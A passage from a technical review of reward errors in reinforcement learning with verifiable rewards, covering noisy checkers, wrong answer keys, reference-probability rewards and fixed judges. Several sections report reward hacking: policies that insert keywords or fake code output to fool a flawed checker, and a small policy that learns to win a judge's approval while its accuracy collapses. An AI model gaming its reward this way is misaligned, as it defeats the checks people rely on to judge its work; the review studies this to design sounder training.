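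The derivation assumes that the error rates are the same for every prompt and every answer. Cai and colleagues also tested error rates that varied by answer format. They kept false positives at 20% but set false negatives at 5% for some formats and 45% for others, so $J$ was 0.75 or 0.35. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average fell from 20.3% to 17.6%, even though $J$ was positive for every format.

A correction based on the false negative rate brought the same model to 31.9%. Cai and colleagues apply their correction after GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, because those two steps would exactly cancel a correction that shifted and rescaled all the rewards beforehand.

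### Random flips

The simplest way to study errors is to take a good checker and reverse its verdicts at random. If each verdict is reversed with probability $p$, both error rates equal $p$ and $J=1-2p$. Reversing 40% of verdicts leaves $J$ at 0.2, and reversing half leaves it at zero.

Gupta and Joshi describe such an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025), who reversed the rewards question by question. With rewards reversed on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without noise. At 50% it learned nothing. These results match the theory, in which a small positive $J$ slows learning without changing where it ends. The result for Llama-3.1-8B doesn't match, because the model collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions, where $J$ is still 0.4.

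In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) compared different arrangements of errors in test results. They trained models on 374 short programming problems from MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), each with three tests, and always evaluated the models with the unaltered tests. In one version, they randomly selected groups of answers and reversed every test result in them. In others, they randomly selected single answers, single tests across a whole group, or individual results to reverse.

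With probability $p$, a whole group is reversed and every advantage $A$ becomes $-A$. The expected advantage is therefore $(1-p)A - pA = (1-2p)A$, which is $J$ times the original. For Qwen3-8B, the average of two late evaluations stayed within one percentage point of the noise-free 0.890 at noise rates up to 20%, and fell by 2.0 points at 30%. Performance dropped substantially at 40% and above.

The same 10% noise rate did more harm when it reversed rewards for individual answers than for whole groups. The best validation score was 0.900 without noise, 0.891 with whole-group reversals, 0.864 with single-answer reversals and 0.854 with reversals of single test results. If a group has eight right answers, a whole-group reversal gives all of them 0, so every advantage is still zero and the reversal does no harm. If each answer has its own 10% chance of reversal, there is a 57% chance that at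 least one gets a different reward from the others, and the resulting policy update is only noise. Plesner and colleagues caution that most of these comparisons use one or two runs, and that the algebra alone doesn't prove which arrangement trains better models.

The title claims more than the results can support. There were only 90 validation problems, and at 20% noise the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The noise also didn't affect the penalty for answers without a code block, so some of the improvement may have come from learning the format. Most importantly, the experiment drew new random errors each time a problem came up, and Plesner and colleagues say they didn't model a checker that makes the same mistake every time.

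### Wrong answer keys

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) examines mistakes that do repeat. Earlier studies had suggested that a policy can learn almost as well from wrong labels as from right ones, even when every label is wrong. Zhu and Kang argue that some of those supposedly wrong labels were right. Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of the apparently wrong model answers Zhu and Kang collected were right, because reference answers were incomplete or the equivalence check had failed. The checker's false negatives therefore made wrong labels look less harmful than they are.

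Zhu and Kang removed the right answers from the training labels and found that policies trained on the remaining wrong labels did 8–10% worse on mathematics benchmarks than those trained on clean data. Gupta and Joshi found that the average drop in score across five benchmarks grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with all labels wrong. In a different task, turning questions into database queries, training on real human mistakes lowered accuracy by 5–12%.

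These labels came from the model's own wrong answers, so the policy is likely to produce them again. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, but the key contains 14, a mistake the policy often makes. If four of eight answers are 14 and three are 12, each 14 gets an advantage of +1 and each 12 gets −1. Random errors in the checker would partly cancel out over repeated attempts, but the wrong key rewards 14 every time the problem comes up.

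Learning to answer 14 on this problem, however, doesn't help the policy earn reward on problems with correct keys, which may be why the loss grows gradually. When every key is wrong, the checker rejects every right answer, so $J$ can't be above zero and the theory predicts no useful learning. Benchmark scores alone are a poor test of that prediction because some models improve even with random rewards.

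### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can calculate the exact answer, so they could deliberately add errors to the checker and still measure true performance throughout training. They call a checker error random if it depends only on whether the model's answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on something in the prompt or the answer, such as format.

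| Fault introduced into the checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Random false positives or false negatives, at 20% or 50% | Mostly slower learning |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer that contains a polite opening word | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer that contains the name of a programming language | Collapse |

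When the checker rejected a format, the policy stopped using it and then learned normally. But false positives earned reward, so training made them more common. When the checker accepted near misses, the false positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 training steps. Nearly every answer then received a reward of 1, which left the policy little to learn from.

The two keywords show how a policy can exploit the same kind of fault with different results. When the keyword was the polite word, the policy added it at the start and otherwise reasoned mostly as before. When it was the programming language, the policy learned to write something that looked like code, then an arbitrary number presented as the code's output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for the polite word and 0.6% for the programming language, compared with 85.6% for a clean checker.

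A keyword is easier to learn than arithmetic because it works on every problem. In a group of eight answers, two might be right, one wrong but containing the keyword, and five wrong without it. The three rewarded answers all get the same advantage, +1.29. The two right answers improve the policy's decimal addition a little, but it still has to work out each new sum, while it can copy the keyword into the next answer unchanged.

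This is also why $J$ before training is a poor guide. If only 1% of wrong answers contain the keyword at first, and the checker makes no other mistakes, $J$ is 0.99. Once every answer contains it, $J$ is zero. The equation is correct at both points, but the policy's learning has changed the false positive rate in it.

A checker with a lower overall error rate can even be worse for training. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer errors but caused a collapse, while the two-sided checker caused only a plateau. A likely reason is that a policy rewarded for near misses on both sides still does best by aiming at the right answer, while one rewarded for near misses on only one side does better by aiming to that side.

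Whether the policy finds a fault depends on how often it triggers the fault by chance and how much it gains when it does. Gupta and Joshi report that the accuracy loss in these experiments followed the product of the trigger's initial frequency and its conditional advantage, which is roughly the extra reward for answers that contain the trigger. The policy didn't exploit a keyword that worked only half the time, because the gain was too small.

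### Why the studies seem to disagree

One paper concludes an imperfect checker is good enough, another that noisy data is destructive, and a third that certain errors almost completely destroy performance. Gupta and Joshi argue that these papers mostly describe different errors. Random errors mainly slow learning. False positives that the policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. Repeated errors that the policy can't turn into a general strategy, such as wrong answer keys for particular problems, either gradually lower accuracy or do limited damage.

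Incomplete test suites offer a check on this explanation because they produce false positives that nobody added on purpose. In a study of MBPP that the review cites, such tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20. The share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow over 800 steps. The policy apparently never learned to exploit the gaps in the tests, so the damage stayed small.

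The explanation doesn't account for Llama-3.1-8B's collapse under random errors that Qwen2.5-7B tolerated. It also only partly explains the losses of up to 30.7 points that Gupta and Joshi cite from purely random flips. The study that found those losses trained for a fixed time with a KL penalty and without clipping. Restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test, and the penalty may explain more of the loss, since it can stop the policy before it reaches the accuracy that clean rewards would give. So the rate of random errors still matters when training time is limited.

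False negatives from real checkers also do more harm than the experiments with sums suggest. Huang and colleagues had a small language model recheck answers that the rule checker had rejected. On mathematics, this raised the policy's average from 55.0% to 57.3%, and more training did not close the gap, though the policy learned to fool another judge that they had fine-tuned for the task. With general-science training data, where the rule checker rejected more than half of the right answers, rechecking raised the score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 41.4% to 45.0%. A policy can easily avoid one forbidden format, but it probably can't avoid false negatives on long formulas, because the checker recognizes only a few of their many correct forms.

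Calling an error "exploitable" is also somewhat circular, because the clearest sign that a policy can exploit an error is that it has done so. The product of frequency and advantage could predict exploitation before it happens, but the evidence for this comes from one arithmetic task. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false positives and false negatives separately on the policy's own answers, at both the start and the end of training. If Egashira and colleagues had measured the keyword fault only at the start, the checker would have seemed almost always right.

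## Can a reference answer be used without a checker?

Some methods use a reference answer without comparing the policy's answer to it, which avoids the trouble rule checkers have with free-text answers. The policy writes its reasoning, the software appends the reference answer, and the reward is the probability the policy assigns to that reference answer. These methods assume that good reasoning makes the right answer easier to predict.

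Any language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a reference answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Computing it takes one pass through the model and no second network.

### VeriFree step by step

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their version VeriFree. One of their training questions asks which type of object astronomers use the period-luminosity relation for when they measure distances. The reference answer is "cepheid variable stars". Training on this question takes four steps:

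1. The policy writes reasoning $z$ for the question $x$ and stops where its answer would begin.
2. The software appends the reference answer $y^*$.
3. The policy computes $\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)$, the probability of the reference after that reasoning. This is the reward.
4. The update makes reasoning with an above-average reward more likely. It also makes the reference answer more likely after each piece of reasoning, in proportion to the reward.

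The proof that this matches RLVR assumes that only one string is correct. An exact-match checker then gives 1 if the sampled answer $y$ is $y^*$ and 0 otherwise. For a given piece of reasoning, its expected reward is

$$\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\,\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*\}=\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)$$

because every term except one is zero. Averaging over the reasoning gives the VeriFree objective:

$$J(\theta)=E_{z\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big]$$

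Exact-match RLVR maximizes the same function, so the two methods push the policy in the same direction on average.

VeriFree gives the same average reward as a checker, with less noise. If the policy would write the reference answer 30% of the time after some reasoning, a checker gives that reasoning a 1 in about three samples out of ten and a 0 in the rest, while VeriFree gives it 0.3 every time. The variance of the RLVR gradient comes partly from sampling the reasoning and partly from sampling the answer. VeriFree removes the second part, so its variance can't be higher.

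A graded reward also helps when every sampled answer would be wrong. Suppose the reference answer has probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 after four pieces of reasoning. Sampling one answer after each would give four wrong answers 83% of the time, and in those cases the model would learn nothing from the group under GRPO. VeriFree uses the probabilities as rewards and compares each with the average of the other three, so the last piece of reasoning gets a small positive advantage of about 0.07.

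### When several answers are right

If several strings are correct, the expected reward from a perfect checker is the sum of their probabilities. VeriFree counts only the probability of the reference string. In the astronomy example, the policy answered "Cepheid variables", which is correct but isn't the reference string.

Suppose that after clear reasoning the policy gives "Cepheid variables" a probability of 0.90 and the reference answer 0.05. After muddled reasoning it gives them 0.30 and 0.10, and the other 0.60 goes to wrong answers. The clear reasoning leads to a right answer 95% of the time and the muddled reasoning 40% of the time. But the reward is the probability of the reference answer, so training would favor the muddled reasoning, which gets 0.10 while the clear reasoning gets 0.05.

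The fourth step reduces this problem by training the policy to write answers the way the references do. That works for consistent habits, such as leaving out units, but not for details that vary between references, such as whether one includes the word "stars". Zhou and colleagues collected several correct versions of each answer to 12,000 mathematics problems, and a 1.7-billion-parameter policy did slightly better when trained with all the versions than with one. The difference is probably larger for free text, which people can reword in many more ways than a number.

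Their main training set avoids much of the difficulty. They kept only questions whose reference answer had fewer than seven tokens and used a 72-billion-parameter model to remove low-quality examples, which left about 61,000. They then trained three Qwen3 base models, and compared VeriFree with training on the verdicts of a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that had the reference answer. These are the scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test:

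| Policy size | Before training | Trained with the judge | Trained with VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| 4 billion | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| 8 billion | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |

Other tests gave mixed results. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the smallest policy scored 30.3 with VeriFree and 36.4 with the judge. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, VeriFree lowered the largest policy's score from 38.2 to 30.5, while the judge raised it to 39.0. VeriFree therefore roughly matches a small judge and saves the memory the judge would need. The tests all have short answers, though, so they don't measure how well the policy writes free text.

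### From a product to a mean

A product of probabilities is very sensitive to a single unlikely token. Suppose the reference has three tokens, and after one piece of reasoning the policy gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9. After a different piece of reasoning, the first token gets 0.01, perhaps because a synonym was more likely there. The product falls from 0.441 to 0.0063, a 70-fold drop, while the mean falls from 0.77 to 0.54.

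Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, use the mean as the reward:

$$r=\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|}\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,z,y^*_{<t})$$

Here $|y^*|$ is the number of tokens in the reference, and $y^*_{<t}$ is the part of the reference before token $t$. In the paper's example, the first token's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.05 while the other two stay at 0.7 and 0.9. The product of the three probabilities becomes five times larger, but their mean rises only from 0.537 to 0.550.

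The mean of the token probabilities is more stable, but it is no longer the probability of giving the right answer. Suppose the reference is "The defendant is not liable", with one token per word, and the reasoning concludes that the defendant is liable. The policy might give "not" a probability of 0.01 and each of the other words 0.95, and the mean would still be 0.76. One decisive token can change the mean of a five-token answer by at most 0.2, and of a 100-token answer by at most 0.01. GRPO rescales the differences within a group, but it also rescales the noise from the other tokens.

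The mean can also be high for reasons unrelated to the reasoning, for example because the question gives the answer away. RLPR therefore computes a second score $r'$ for the reference with no reasoning before it, and uses the improvement as the reward:

$$\hat r=\mathrm{clip}(r-r',\,0,\,1)$$

Subtracting $r'$, the score without reasoning, has no effect by itself under GRPO, because all the answers to a prompt share the same $r'$ and GRPO already subtracts the group's average. The correction changes the advantages only because negative differences are clipped to zero, which gives all reasoning that did worse than no reasoning the same penalty, however bad it was. Suppose four pieces of reasoning score 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and $r'$ is 0.5. The clipped rewards are 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0, which changes the advantages from +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26 to +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90.

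RLPR also drops prompts whose rewards vary little within the group, using a threshold that follows the recent average of that variation. This replaces the usual filter, which removes groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and can't be applied directly to continuous rewards.

Yu and colleagues removed these parts one at a time and tested the resulting policies on TheoremQA, a set of science problems that require theorems, and on Minerva. Without the correction for answers that were likely anyway, the scores fell by 2.7 and 2.4 points. Without the filter, they fell by 2.9 and 1.4. Replacing the mean with a product lowered both scores by about 22 points, to below their starting values. The training data had no seven-token limit, so the last result is also evidence that VeriFree depends on its short references.

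### Does the probability agree with human judgment?

To test the reward itself, Yu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt from an existing model and had people mark them as right or wrong. They kept 50 mathematics prompts and 50 general prompts, each with both right and wrong answers. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one to the same prompt, counting a tie as half. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

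On the general questions, the rule checker had an AUC of 0.61, and a judge trained for this task had 0.69. The probability reward did at least 20% better than the judge, so its AUC was at least about 0.83 if the gain is relative, or 0.89 if it is in percentage points. On mathematics, the rule checker had 0.95 and the judge 0.92, and the probability reward beat the judge by at least 2%. Even a model with half a billion parameters gave better scores than the judge on both sets.

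For an assessor that outputs only 0 or 1, the AUC equals $(1+J)/2$, where $J$ is one minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. The rule checker's AUC of 0.61 on general questions therefore corresponds to a $J$ of only 0.22. A graded score has an advantage in this comparison because it rarely produces ties, which also helps under GRPO. But 50 prompts per set is a small sample, and the test does not measure how the ranking changes as the policy trains on it.

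The gains from training were smaller than the difference in AUC might suggest. Yu and colleagues used 77,687 questions from WebInstruct, a collection of questions from the web, after removing mathematics and easy prompts. They trained the same models with RLPR and with a rule checker, and averaged the scores on seven reasoning benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Rule checker | RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|
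| Gemma2-2B | 19.9 | 25.3 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.6 | 38.5 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9 | 52.6 | 53.6 |

A far more accurate reward added only one point for Qwen, which fits the evidence that false negatives mostly slow learning, but the same change added almost four points for Llama. General Reasoner, a policy that other researchers had trained with the judge, averaged 52.0. VeriFree averaged 49.4, but Yu and colleagues ran this competing method themselves because its developers had released results only for Qwen3.

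These rewards have an advantage that the scores don't reflect. They never grade the policy's own final answer, so a phrase that persuades a judge to accept a wrong answer has no effect unless it also makes the reference answer more likely.

### LaTRO and JEPO

Two related methods start from $\log E_z[\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)]$, the log of the reference answer's average probability over all the reasoning the model might write. A few samples give a biased estimate of this quantity, so both methods maximize a lower bound on it. The bound comes from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average.

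*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) presents JEPO, which samples the reasoning from the policy being trained. In its simplest form, the bound is

$$\log E_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big]\ \ge\ E_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big]$$

LaTRO, which Chen, Feng and colleagues proposed in 2024, bounds the log-probability of the reference when a fixed copy of the model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, writes the reasoning:

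$$\log E_{z\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big]\ \ge\ E_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid x)\big)$$

The first term on the right is the same as JEPO's, and the second is a KL penalty on the reasoning.

These bounds can be loose. If the reference answer has a probability of 0.9 after one piece of reasoning and 0.001 after another, the log of the average is −0.80, but the average of the logs is −3.51. JEPO's main version averages the probabilities from several samples before taking the log, which brings the bound closer to the target.

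The logarithm also changes which improvements the policy learns most from. Raising the reference's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3 to the log, the same amount as raising it from 0.1 to 1. VeriFree uses the probability itself, so the second improvement adds 100 times as much to the reward as the first.

Unlike VeriFree, JEPO and LaTRO train the policy to write the reference answer with full weight, however bad the reasoning was. Zhou and colleagues give the example of reasoning that ends with a total of 7 apples when the right answer is 6. JEPO and LaTRO still teach the policy to answer 6 after that reasoning, while VeriFree gives the example little weight because the policy was unlikely to answer 6 there. Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that training with full weight could teach the policy to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning.

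The papers disagree about how well log-probability rewards work on mathematics. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier version of the JEPO paper as evidence that such methods consistently do worse than RLVR, while *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* describes JEPO as competitive. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, a set of competition problems. When the model always chose its most likely next token, it solved 43.3% of the test problems after training with log-probability and 42.7% after ordinary RLVR. When it sampled tokens in proportion to their probabilities, it solved 34.7% after log-probability training and 41.4% after RLVR. A log reward heavily penalizes near-certainty in a wrong answer, so the model learns to leave some probability on alternatives, and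 sampling sometimes picks them.

### Long answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues also tested these rewards where the reference is a long text. One of their datasets has about 50,000 mathematical proofs. They measured perplexity, which is the inverse of the typical probability per token of the reference, so lower is better. These are the results for the Llama model:

| Training | Perplexity | Average length of reasoning, in tokens |
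|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 474 |
| Probability, as in VeriFree | 3.62 | 470 |
| Mean token probability, similar to RLPR | 3.05 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 |
| JEPO | 3.04 | 34 |
| Supervised training on the proofs, without reasoning | 3.04 | 5 |

VeriFree's reward had almost no effect because the product of the token probabilities is so small. A perplexity of 3.62 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.28, and 100 such tokens in a row have a probability of about $10^{-56}$. The update in this experiment didn't divide by the rewards' standard deviation, so tiny rewards produced tiny updates.

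The other rewards did improve the perplexity, but the policy almost stopped reasoning. The lengths include formatting tokens, so a nine-token output contains almost no reasoning. The result was no better than supervised training to predict the proofs. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found a likely cause in the original model. Its longer reasoning tended to go with a lower log-probability for the reference, so training could raise the reward at once by shortening the reasoning. On short mathematics answers, the reasoning also shrank at first but then recovered.

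They tried to prevent the collapse with a stronger KL penalty and with a penalty for short reasoning. Both kept the reasoning long, but the perplexity got worse. Before reinforcement learning, they also tried supervised training on answers that followed reasoning. This kept the reasoning length stable, but the final results only matched plain supervised training. They didn't test subtracting the score without reasoning, as RLPR does. That might weaken the incentive to stop reasoning, because empty reasoning would then earn a reward close to zero.

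More training might also change the result. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* reports that JEPO does better than supervised training on data without a usable check, and that generating reasoning helps with long proofs. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that those runs were about ten times longer, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. So the reward may work on long answers with much more compute.

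Even then, lower perplexity only means that the policy predicts the reference text better, not that its own proofs are correct. So the "Yes" that Dash and colleagues give this family for open-ended tasks is well supported for short free-text answers, but much less so for long ones.

### Trusted text and correct paraphrases

The reference answer matters more without a checker. If the reference is wrong, training rewards reasoning that leads to the wrong answer, and VeriFree, JEPO and LaTRO also train the policy to write that answer directly. These methods therefore need a reliable reference answer for every prompt. Web collections contain many question-and-answer pairs, but VeriFree and RLPR used a stronger model to filter them.

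Two papers from 2026 try to give more credit to correct paraphrases. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* measures the probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer after writing its own. A policy that has just written "Cepheid variables" should assign a high probability to "cepheid variable stars", so the paraphrase earns partial credit. This again depends on the policy's ability to match equivalent answers.

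Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, argue that rewards like RLPR's make the policy overfit to the reference's wording. Their method adds a bonus for answers that differ from it within a limit. If $r(y^*)$ is the mean token probability of the reference and $r(y)$ that of the policy's own answer, the reward is

$$\bar r=\alpha\,r(y^*)+\beta\,\Delta r\cdot\mathbf{1}\Big[\Delta r\le \frac{r(y^*)}{\gamma}\Big],\qquad \Delta r=\max\big(r(y^*)-r(y),\,0\big)$$

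where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ add up to 1 and $\gamma$ sets the limit. The reasoning behind the bonus is that if the policy could easily have written the reference, a slightly less likely answer is probably right too. But nothing in the formula checks this. A wrong answer with a mean of 0.7 earns the same bonus as a correct paraphrase with a mean of 0.7.

DARL raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six reasoning benchmarks to 51.3, from 50.0 with RLPR. Most of the gain came from AIME 2024, which rose from 16.3 to 23.3, while the average on the other five rose from 56.7 to 56.9. Llama's overall average was 38.2, compared with 38.1. Huang, Lin and colleagues report much larger gains of about 12 points each on logic puzzles and programming. The gain on writing was 3.35 points, as judged by a 7-billion-parameter model, even though correct answers vary most in writing and the method should help most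 there.

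## What changes when a fixed judge gives the reward?

Unlike a reward based on the probability of a reference answer, a fixed judge can check whether the policy's own answer is right, even when the prompt has no reference answer. But the reward then depends on how well another model distinguishes good answers from bad ones, and training pushes the policy towards whatever that model scores highly.

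### What the judge sees

Fixed judges differ in what they learn from and in what they see when they score an answer. A preference reward model, the kind that RLHF uses, learns from pairs of answers that people have ranked. If $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the standard training loss, as Aggarwal and colleagues give it, is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the preferred answer, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. Scores of 2 for the preferred answer and 1 for the other give a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, the loss is 1.31. Only the difference matters, so a high score means that people would probably prefer the answer, not that it is correct. These models output a number and no text, and are also called scalar reward models.

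Other judges are language models that give a verdict, often after written reasoning. Some receive a reference answer, and others receive only the prompt and the policy's answer.

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the reference answer helps. It used 2,000 answers to reasoning problems. Human annotators judged half of them correct, so guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Accuracy with the reference answer | Accuracy without it |
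|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61.0% | 55.4% |

The 32-billion-parameter judge without the reference answer was less accurate than the 1.7-billion-parameter judge with it. Yan and colleagues tested scalar reward models on an easier task, scoring the right answer to each problem above the wrong one. The models did this for 62% to 78% of the problems.

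### A fixed judge can still be fooled

A fixed judge scores a given answer the same way throughout training, apart from any randomness in its output, so the policy can raise its reward only by changing its answers. But the policy can still learn to write answers that the judge scores too highly.

Researchers studied this problem in preference reward models before language-model judges became common. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained other reward models, called proxies, on its labels, and then trained policies on the proxies' scores. As a policy moved further from its starting point, its gold score rose at first and then fell, which the paper calls overoptimization.

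*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the formula for the gold score in this earlier work as

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where $d$ measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting version $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy's size and training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The score is back to zero, its starting value, when $d$ is $e$ times larger. In terms of KL divergence, the policy has then moved about 7.4 times as far as at the peak.

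The same formula fitted methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, so the rise and fall isn't specific to fixed judges. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 paper varied the amount of preference data but didn't find an explicit law for how the curve depends on it.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) ran a similar test with language-model judges that had no reference answer. It trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The judge assessed whether the final answer was correct, and the reward was its preference for "Yes" over "No". The table shows the results on 200 held-out problems after 150 training steps.

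| Judge | Policy | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.5B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.5B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

In one problem, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy had to find how many pictures three people drew altogether. It correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge missed the error and gave the answer a reward of 0.82 out of 1.

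To check whether the training recipe was at fault, Wang repeated it with rewards based on the known answers. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points on 500 problems, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 9.6. The smaller policy's gain of 2.2 points could have been due to chance. So the judge explains why the larger policy didn't improve, but the smaller one might not have improved much in 150 steps with any reward. That wouldn't explain the smaller policy's fall to 2%, since nothing like it happened with correct rewards.

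The problem would not have been visible in the accuracy of the sampled answers during training, which rose early in 11 of the 12 combinations of policy and judge. In the four combinations that Wang checked at step 50, it rose mostly because the policy gave its most likely answer more consistently, not because that answer was right more often.

### Writing without a reference or a rubric

Wang could detect the failure because word problems have right answers. *Writing-Zero*, from a team at Alibaba, applies a fixed judge to creative writing, where there is no reference answer and nobody writes a rubric for each prompt, though the judge's instructions contain some general writing principles. Given a request and two answers, the judge writes criteria suited to that pair, then a critique, then a score from 0 to 10 for each answer.

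Training the judge still required human preferences. The team started with 30,000 pairs of writing samples and kept about 10,000 in which a scalar reward model scored the preferred answer high and well above the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged 1,000 of these pairs in both orders. It favored whichever answer came first about 60% of the time, so the team kept only the 500 pairs for which it chose the preferred answer in both orders. A 32-billion-parameter model learned the critique format from Claude's critiques of those 500 pairs. Reinforcement learning then gave the model a reward of +1 for scoring the preferred answer at least two points higher than the other, less than 1 for scoring it higher by a smaller margin, and −1 for scoring it lower.

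GRPO needs a separate score for each answer, while this judge only compares two. The team therefore introduced a variant called Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO). For each prompt, BRPO picks one of the policy's answers at random and compares the whole group with it. An answer that beats the chosen one gets an advantage of +1, and any other answer gets −1. Two answers from the same policy are equally likely to win, so the average advantage is about zero without GRPO's normalization. (It is slightly lower if the judge often gives ties, because a tie counts as a loss.)

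The randomly chosen answer can be so good or so bad that nearly all the others get the same advantage. BRPO skips the prompt if the advantages add up to more than 60% of the group size in either direction. With 16 answers, this happens when 13 or more of the advantages have the same sign. The team also considered comparing new answers with the best ones from an earlier round, but the older answers became too easy to beat as the policy improved.

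*Writing-Zero* compares BRPO with GRPO on the scores of a scalar reward model. Both runs started from Qwen3-32B-Base.

| Training | WritingBench | In-house writing test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Scalar reward model with GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Pairwise judge with BRPO | 8.29 | 3.84 |

The policy trained with the scalar reward model scored highest on WritingBench, a public benchmark, although the team found that some of its answers had turned into gibberish. It also added explanations of how well it had met the request, which were on average seven times as long as those from the policy trained with the pairwise judge.

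This clearly shows how a scalar reward model can fail, but it is weaker evidence for the pairwise judge. The two runs differ in both the judge and the algorithm, so either could explain the difference. The in-house test also relies on a learned reward model, which the team trained on preferences about answers to the same 211 requests. Human evaluators compared policies trained from a different starting model, which had already been fine-tuned on examples. They preferred the policy trained with the pairwise judge to its starting model by 47 to 13, with 106 ties. They preferred the same policy to the one trained with the scalar reward model by 28 to 18, with 120 ties, but that difference could easily be chance.

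### Training the judge on the policy's answers

The judge in *Writing-Zero* learns from an existing set of preferences. In Aggarwal and colleagues' RLLM, the judge instead learns from the starting policy's answers. It gets a reward of 1 when its verdict matches GPT-OSS-120B's label and 0 otherwise, then stays fixed while the policy trains.

The table shows how a 1.7-billion-parameter policy did on five mathematics competitions after training with different judges. None of them saw reference answers.

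| Source of the reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 35.20 |
| Athene, a general scalar reward model, 8B | 29.75 |
| AceMath, a scalar reward model for mathematics, 7B | 36.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as judge | 35.67 |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 41.29 |
| Qwen3-32B as judge, without further training | 41.88 |
| Qwen3-32B trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers | 41.08 |
| Qwen3-32B trained on Qwen3-8B's answers | 40.41 |
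| Qwen3-32B trained on the starting policy's answers | 43.41 |

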